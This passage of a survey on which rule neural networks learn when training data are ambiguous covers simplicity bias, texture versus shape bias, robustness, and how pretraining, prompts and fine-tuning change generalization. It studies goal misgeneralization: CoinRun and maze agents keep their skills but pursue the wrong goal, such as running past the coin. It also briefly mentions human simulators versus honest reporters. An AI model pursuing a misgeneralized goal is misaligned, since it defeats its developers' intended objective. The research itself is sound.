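The score for h₂ is the remaining percentage, because an answer that breaks one rule must match the other. A score of 50% means the learner has no overall preference.

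This score shows the direction of a bias but is a poor measure of its strength. To measure the strength, researchers mix a few labeled conflicting cases into the training data and see how many it takes to change the outcome.

### The simplest cue alone

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simple rules when a more complicated cue predicts the label just as well. They made images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle below. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. After training four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance with random digits, but were as accurate and confident as before with random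 vehicles. The networks had ignored the vehicles completely, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. They generated artificial data with 50 coordinates. One cut on the first coordinate separated the classes, while each of the other coordinates needed four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands. Networks of several kinds used only the first coordinate, and one did so even when the data had 249 banded coordinates. The researchers proved, for a simplified version of the data, that gradient descent builds up the weights on the simple coordinate while the weights on the banded one hardly move from their random starting values.

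The networks preferred the simple coordinate even when it made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of the banded coordinates predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one. They got about 95% of new cases right but between 98% and nearly 100% of the training cases, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning the rule that explained them. They had enough data to learn the bands, because they learned them perfectly when the simple coordinate was missing. Combining several networks did not end the reliance on the simplest cue, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

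These results count against intended generalization only where the intended rule is the more complicated one. In the images of digits and vehicles, neither rule is the intended one, and a person asked to sort them might well go by the digits too. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. Nobody can list all the cues in an ordinary photograph and rank them by simplicity.

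More data can sometimes overcome a simple cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels, given the rule.

As an invented example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so after about 3,100 examples the intended rule needs fewer bits in total than the shortcut plus its corrections. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

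More data can't help if the shortcut is right on every example, as with the huskies on snow. Even when the data include exceptions, real training may not find the shortest description, since some networks in the 2020 experiments memorized the exceptions instead.

### Texture and shape

The best-known test of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, which build up an answer from small patches of the image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture nearly always indicate the same category, since things shaped like cats have fur. The researchers used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280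 images in which shape and texture could indicate different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. This percentage, known as shape bias, was much lower for four networks: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

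The training photographs made a texture rule easy to learn. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five predictions 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer predicted the label, and ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture could therefore learn either rule, depending on the training data.

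Later work has weakened the claim that networks classify images by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) notes that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. The borrowed textures also included color and fragments of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

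Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept. They blurred fine texture while keeping edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the images into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object.

| Share of original accuracy kept | No fine texture | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
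|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The older kind of network depends most on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a wheel. This is still unlike human vision, but a better training recipe removes much of the difference. Networks also relied on different cues in different fields, in ways that make sense. Those trained on medical images depended more on color, which matters in diagnosing skin and tissue. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, where a field or a residential area looks more like a pattern than an object.

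*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found further faults in the 2018 test. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When networks could answer with any of their labels, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. With new images that showed shape or texture more clearly, ResNet-50 had almost no bias toward either, with a texture score of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the old test.

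These corrections matter because researchers had treated the texture result as a leading example of networks learning an inhuman rule. But the newer tests measure how well a network can use each cue, while intended generalization depends on which cue it follows when the two disagree.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The same design can test which goal an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally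 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. This can happen when the training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines as the same policies being best for both in every situation that training covers. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue either objective elsewhere, depending on its inductive bias.

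An agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so a fair test needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. After missing the coin, it could keep jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. An agent built by another method, called ACE, turned back for the coin in the same situation.

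Other games gave similar results:

- **The maze with cheese.** In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway.
- **The maze with lines and gems.** The agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color instead of shape.
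- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although this earned nothing extra.

Choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines. The training data don't determine which was intended, and it isn't obvious what a person would choose. The experiment therefore measures the agent's preference but not how far it is from a human one. The coin experiment is a clearer case, since anyone who has played such games would guess that the goal is to get the coin.

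A little variety in training can correct the agent. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved its behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

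Developers can also search for useful variety automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a second program to choose the training levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the reward it earned and the most it could have earned. An agent that runs past coins has high regret wherever the coin is in the middle, so it gets more practice on those levels. This reduces goal misgeneralization, but only if such levels exist and their rewards are correct. For Christiano's vault, the correct reward would be missing.

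### Pretraining on images and captions

All these agents, and most of the image networks, learned from narrow data. Large-scale pretraining changes the results on the 2018 cue-conflict images considerably. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, an image model with a shape bias of 87%. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three systems that generate images from text. To turn two of them into classifiers, they added noise to a test image, had the system restore it once for each possible label, and picked the label whose restored version was closest to the original. The third, Parti, gave a probability for each label directly. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about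 pictures.

| System | What it learned from | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with added noise | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet repainted in random styles | 81% |
| ViT-L | A larger version of ImageNet | 42% |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion images | 87% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 57% or 80%, depending on the prompt |
| Vision-language models answering questions | Images and text | 53–74% |
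| Parti, Stable Diffusion, Imagen | Generating images from text | 92%, 93%, 99% |

Newer models generally score closer to people, but the faults in the 2018 images also affect these scores, and a high score can have a mundane cause. Jaini and colleagues suspect that Imagen reached 99% partly because it was trained with noise, which hides fine texture and leaves the outline. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same kind of noise, and its shape bias rose to 57%, or 78% when the test images were noisy too. Apart from the labels, that network had no captions or human concepts to learn from.

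Changing the prompt can also change a model's shape bias, even when its weights stay the same. CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one wording of the prompt and 57% with an average over 80 wordings. Gavrikov and colleagues used prompts to steer a vision-language model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. They found that the image-processing part of the model passes on both cues, and the language part then tends to suppress one of them. The implicit prior of such a model therefore includes how it interprets the request. This gives users some control over which rule the model follows, but none of the prompts raised its shape bias to the human level.

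The tests that don't use the 2018 images also favor pretraining. In the shuffling experiment, CLIP came closest to people across all conditions. Two vision transformers trained without captions, DeiT and Swin, kept 73% and 71% of their accuracy under the fine shuffle, so captions may help without being essential. Kim and colleagues found a consistent shape bias in OpenCLIP models, which learn from captioned images, and in DINOv2 models, which learn from images alone.

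Training on text can introduce a different preference that people don't share. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographs of places. When asked which country a photograph showed, Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the text 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 56.8% of the time. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, Gemini flagged only 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini only 13.9%. Both models are small and no longer new, but *C³PO* (2026), which tests models on conflicting video, sound, images and text, found a large gap between people and leading models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro. The models often relied on text or sound over what was visible. Gemini had generated the test's examples, which if anything should have helped it.

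Pretraining has made object recognition more human-like, and older measurements of texture bias are a poor guide to current models. But it has not generally made models weigh evidence as people do. A model trained on far more text than images may rely too much on writing, just as a network trained on ImageNet may rely too much on small details.

### How much text it takes

Language models allow a more direct test of the idea that pretraining makes human concepts easy to use. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also used the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Then they fine-tuned each version to sort sentences into two classes.

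In each task, a linguistic rule and a surface rule both fit the training data. In one task, the linguistic rule was whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the surface rule was whether the sentence contained the word "the". Every training sentence met both conditions or neither, while every test sentence met exactly one. Pairing four linguistic rules with five surface rules gave 20 tasks.

The researchers first checked that the models could learn each rule when only that rule fit the training data. Most could, even after little pretraining, although two of the linguistic rules needed about 100 million words of it. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words preferred linguistic rules with any regularity, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

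They then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. The more a model had read, the fewer of these sentences it needed:

| Words in pretraining | Share of conflicting sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
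| About 30 billion | Already in transition at 0% |

In one typical task, 10 exceptions among 10,000 sentences were enough for the model with the most pretraining to switch to the intended rule. The earlier networks that relied on a simple coordinate were trained on far more exceptions but did not switch. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that pretraining can make the intended rule much easier to learn.

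The experiment partly supports the optimistic view. The preference for human-like rules grew with the amount of human text, and current models are trained on much more than 30 billion words. But a model can have a concept long before it prefers to use it, so learning the concepts in the human rule is not enough to make a model follow that rule. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words is also imperfect, because the 30-billion-word model came from another team and was trained on a wider range of text.

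The preference also varied by feature. The models seldom sorted sentences by length, but they had a strong tendency to sort them by whether they were capitalized like titles. Averaging over 20 tasks hides these differences.

### Ambiguous examples and instructions

Current language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models prompts with 16 examples that fit two different rules. In one case, the examples labeled 1 were positive movie reviews and those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed whether it was sorting by opinion or by topic.

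Researchers compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, a version further trained to follow instructions. Both models strongly tended to sort reviews by opinion rather than by length, punctuation or the presence of the word "food". On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained model used meaning. On comments labeled for toxicity, neither model clearly favored one rule.

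The bias towards meaning matches what most people would expect, but it can cause misgeneralization when a user wants a different rule. Averaged over all the tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the less usual rule in 30.5% of cases where the two rules conflicted. An instruction to use that rule raised this to 54.7%, and adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. For some cues, including punctuation, the model went on sorting reviews by opinion despite instructions and unambiguous examples.

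*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gave people and language models the same ambiguous tasks. Each sentence had two features, such as whether it mentioned an animal and whether it mentioned an outdoor place, and only one of them determined the label. With two examples and a clear instruction, people were nearly perfect, and the two best models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Most other models did badly, including the original GPT-3 at full size and smaller models trained on human feedback. Human-like performance needed both scale and feedback, so pretraining alone does not explain it.

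In another test, the learners had no instruction and had to work out the rule as they saw up to 20 labeled examples. Here text-davinci-002 did better than people but worse than an ideal learner, which answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out one of the two features.

Tamkin and colleagues also found a difference between human and model priors. When the instruction hid the relevant feature and the two examples fit both rules, people and models generally guessed. But when the feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", people got every answer right. Apparently they, unlike the models, assumed the "not" was the relevant feature. Few experiments measure human and model priors on the same ambiguous data, and this one found that they differed even on very simple sentences.

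A developer can change the prior directly. Fine-tuning ordinary language models on a small set of ambiguous tasks, with answers that showed the desired rule, greatly improved their accuracy on other ambiguous tasks without large-scale human feedback. The models had evidently learned something general about finding the intended task, rather than just a few more tasks.

In later work on newer models, the ambiguity usually comes from what a user leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tests 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, with an automatic check for each. Models often met requirements that the prompt did not mention, but they did so inconsistently. When a developer updated the model, performance was more likely to drop on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Writing every requirement into the prompt did not solve the problem, because the models had trouble following so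 many instructions at once.

Another test uses short programming tasks with missing details. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that models wrote ten programs that all behaved identically on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks in one collection, depending on the model and the benchmark version. The models had settled on one interpretation, often not the intended one. Even 25 attempts were not enough to find the intended program reliably. A model's consistency is therefore weak evidence that it has understood the request, and developers who check for ambiguity by seeing whether repeated answers differ will miss many cases.

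### Rules that nobody thought to test

An experiment with two cues shows which one a model's answers match more often, and how that changes with scale, data and prompts. It can't establish that the model follows either cue, because the scores for h₁ and h₂ always add up to 100%, even if the model uses a third rule. Suppose a model sorts reviews by how formal they are, a feature that neither rule uses. If formality is unrelated to opinion or topic, the model scores 50% on each rule and appears to be guessing. If the positive reviews in the test happen to be more formal, the model appears to sort by opinion.

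This is roughly what happened with texture. The 2018 experiment compared only shape and texture, and a test with more options seven years later suggested that networks rely on small pieces of shape. Tamkin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that each of their tasks allows for only two candidate rules, although the number of possible rules may be infinite.

Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to see whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall behind the coin or simply moving right, and the results favored moving right. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a location. This difference gives some support to Belrose and Pope's doubts about treating a goal as a single component inside a network.

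A partial remedy is to try many more conflicts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes agents from over 100 training pipelines and tests each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The aim is to predict from an agent's training how it will act in a new environment. A search this broad is more likely to find an unexpected rule, but someone still has to design the environments and notice the pattern.

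## Accuracy on new kinds of data and agreement with human answers

A tester who can't list every rule a model might follow can still check whether its answers stay correct on a new kind of data, and whether its answers and mistakes resemble people's. Both checks work on trained models and require no control over the training data. They are indirect, because a model can be right for the wrong reason, and a model that copied people perfectly would also copy their errors.

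### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

Researchers usually test image models' accuracy on new kinds of data with ImageNet and other test sets that show the same categories differently. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds, ImageNet-R contains art and other depictions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

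Ranking models by their accuracy on a new set is misleading, because a model that does better on the old set usually does better on the new one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new test. β is the accuracy on the new test expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same acc₁, based on a line fitted to many such models.

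In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new test. But suppose, with invented numbers for β, that ordinary models with 80% on the standard test get 69% on the new one, and those with 90% get 83%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second has −7.

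Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Techniques that protected networks against artificial changes, such as added noise, often gave little or no protection against natural ones. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and it didn't help reliably. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above the line that predicts accuracy on new data from accuracy on the standard test, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google was slightly below it.

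### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP did much better. It learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a picture by choosing the category name that fits best, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, found that this method reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural variations by up to 75%. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found no improvement over standard models on ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially corrupted photographs.

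Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from most earlier networks in its larger training set, more varied images, use of captions instead of labels, written prompts at test time and loss function. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size alone by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

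To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with the usual category labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust. They also took 15 million captioned web pictures, searched the captions for category names, discarded the rest of the text and trained an ordinary classifier. It did about as well as CLIP-style training. They concluded that the variety of the images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into categories.

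This result is some evidence against the idea that human language gives a network human concepts and so makes it generalize as people do. If that were the main reason for CLIP's success, captions should have helped even when the pictures stayed the same. The experiment doesn't settle the question for larger models, because a network can learn little about language from half a million captions. But the result fits the view in the blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever model biases.

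Varied data could also help simply by containing pictures much like those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. From about 200 million images, they removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to an ImageNet-Sketch drawing than any ImageNet training image was. CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still well above the roughly 14% predicted by the trend for ordinary ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on photographs. Close matches therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage.

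A year later, some of the same researchers came to a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the earlier filter had removed drawings similar to the test drawings but left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training data. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and graphics. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million photographs with almost no renditions among them.

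| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The relative drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap. Adding photographs did help a little, because a model trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

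The two findings are compatible. The 2023 filter removed the drawings of dogs most like the test drawings but left drawings of cats and chairs, so CLIP could still learn what drawings are like and combine that with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. The 2024 filter removed nearly all drawings, and CLIP could not learn the style from photographs alone, though people largely can.

Generalization is unreliable even for new combinations of a known style and a known object. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP can't handle such combinations at all without a variety of styles in training, and that it sometimes does worse on them than on an entirely new style. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a similar failure in systems that join a pretrained image model to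 a pretrained language model. The joined system failed to detect concepts such as "zebra" when the data used to connect the two models contained no examples of them, even though each model may already represent those concepts.

Much of web-trained models' apparent good generalization therefore comes from having fewer truly new cases to handle. This is still useful, since a model trained on thousands of pictures of huskies on grass doesn't need to rely on snow, and most developers would be content with that. But it gives little support to the idea that networks extrapolate as people do, and it doesn't help with Christiano's vault, where the correct labels are missing.

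### What fine-tuning can undo

Adapting a pretrained model to a narrower task can make it less robust. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features (the numbers it uses to represent a picture) with ImageNet's labeled photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the natural variations fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that almost all of the benefit in effective robustness disappeared, and leaves open whether the gain on ImageNet came from spurious cues.

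That experiment kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a final layer on top, a method called linear probing. Full fine-tuning also changes the features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten datasets. Fine-tuning was more accurate on data like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on out-of-distribution data (59% against 66%).

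They explain this with a simplified network,

f(x) = v · Bx,

in which B turns an input x into features and v turns the features into an answer. Linear probing trains only v. Fine-tuning trains both, but gradient descent changes B only in directions that occur in the training data.

An invented example shows how fine-tuning can distort a pretrained feature. Suppose the feature is x₁ + x₂ and the correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is zero in every training example. Linear probing learns only a multiplier v for the feature. It finds v = 2, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 also changes the feature, and ends with v at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was always zero in training, so x₂ contributes 1.25x₂ to the model's answer instead of 2x₂.

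The pretrained features already treated the two inputs correctly, and fine-tuning on correct labels undid this without any sign in the training error. Kumar and colleagues found that the features change less if the final layer is trained first and the whole network is fine-tuned afterwards. On familiar data, this method did 1% better than ordinary fine-tuning, and on out-of-distribution data it did 10% better. Ordinary fine-tuning could still do better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor or the new data were close to the old.

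The optimistic view therefore requires both good pretraining and later training that preserves what the model learned from it. A developer who tests only on data like the fine-tuning data won't notice if that learning is lost.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can test language models by changing the rules of a familiar task. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary notation but 82 in base 9. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, while someone who has memorized sums will answer 81 each time. Since the instructions state the rule, a model that answers 81 in base 9 has not applied the intended rule.

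*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared GPT-4, PaLM-2 and other language models on ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks. The models did worse on the altered versions, but those that were better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one too, which suggests that they had learned something general as well as the familiar case. There were exceptions, such as a spatial reasoning task on which GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning had the best accuracy under ordinary conditions but lost the most when the conditions changed.

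*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a reason to expect such failures. Language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, so the paper predicts that they will do better when the correct answer is likely text, and to a lesser degree when the input is, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. For example, forming an acronym from the first letters of some words takes the same steps whether the result is a common word or nonsense, but models should do better when it is a common word.

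Later training on reasoning reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It did considerably better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate on common examples and common versions of a task than on rare ones, and it used fewer thinking tokens on the common ones. The implicit prior from pretraining still affected its answers on tasks that the instructions fully specified. Current models are far stronger than o1, and the best evidence on how they perform in unfamiliar situations comes from games.

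### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small games on a grid of colored cells. Nobody tells the players what the controls do or how to win, so they have to find out by trying things. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people solved completely the first time they saw them.

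The score for a level depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a good human player:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap for systems that beat the human figure. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% overall. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, report that by October language models with well-designed harnesses, meaning added software for memory and planning, had reached saturated performance on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

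In March, the foundation argued that AI models reason well only in areas they already know. Success on the public games counts against this, but some of it could come from preparation. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation had also warned that developers could train on masses of lookalike games, and it had seen signs of something similar with its older puzzles. Those puzzles use numbers to stand for colors, and Gemini 3 used the correct color for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt did not contain the code. The foundation scores models on ARC-AGI-3 using private games that it deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful.

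Liu and colleagues compared how people and language models play the public games. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 250 published records of AI play, with and without harnesses. The two groups shared many habits. People drew analogies to things outside the game in 25.7% of their successful games, and language models did so in 21.8% of theirs. One person, for example, took an object for a teleport pipe from Mario. Of the mistaken beliefs about a game's rules that the researchers identified, people later corrected 11 of 15 and successful models corrected 451 of 593, about three quarters in each case.

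People described rules loosely more often than the AI models did, for instance saying that an enemy follows the player without giving the exact delay. People did this in half of their games, compared with 14.3% of the successful AI games. They also explored more often without a particular hypothesis. The comparison is between speech and written records, so some of the difference may come from how each group reports its thinking.

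Success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules, but it is weak evidence about which rule a model picks when several fit, because the game gives feedback that rules out wrong ones. A player with a wrong idea of the goal fails to finish the level, notices this and tries something else. The CoinRun agent had always succeeded in training by running to the right, and nothing corrected it afterwards. An honest reporter and a human simulator could both get a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, since both would have good reason to find out how to win.

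### Whether networks make people's mistakes

Two viewers who are each right 80% of the time may be wrong about entirely different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency. It takes the share of pictures on which both viewers are right or both are wrong, and compares it with the share that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

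If each viewer is right on 80% of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means they always err on the same pictures, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

By this measure, convolutional networks in 2020 were very similar to one another, whatever their architecture, but their consistency with people was little better than chance. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus, 2021) extended the comparison to newer networks, including CLIP, and to 17 sets of out-of-distribution images. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets but still made different mistakes. Consistency with people often improved as training sets grew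 from a million images towards a billion.

More recent models have widened their lead over people in accuracy without becoming reliably more like them. On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images made to test web-trained models, the best models outperformed people, and error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. The paper suggests that better performance on such tests now means less human-like vision. Human answers also become a poorer standard as images get worse. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that under severe distortion, even people seldom give the same wrong answers as one another.

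Making different mistakes from people is weak evidence against intended generalization. The makers of a dog classifier want it to identify the breed, and would be glad if it recognized a husky in an image too blurred for people to do so. High consistency isn't always desirable either, since the human simulator in Christiano's vault example would share all its supervisor's mistakes. Low error consistency is more useful as a warning that a network reaches its answers differently from people, so its accuracy on one kind of image may not carry over to another as a person's would.

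The tasks that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested both on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models in July 2026, solved 9 of 85 items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. This gap may not last, since AI systems made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3's public games within months. But it shows that a model's success on problems people find hard doesn't reliably predict its success on problems they find easy. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also cites research on reasoning puzzles in which difficulty for people did not correlate with difficulty for AI.

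Networks can also be compared with people on questions that have no correct answer. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs. The choice is obvious with a cat, a dog and a car, but with a dog, a bone and a wolf it depends on what the person thinks matters. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared people's choices with the distances between the same pictures in a network's features. Because people disagree with each other, no model could match more than about 67% of their choices, and guessing would match 33%. A network's size and architecture made almost no difference to its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

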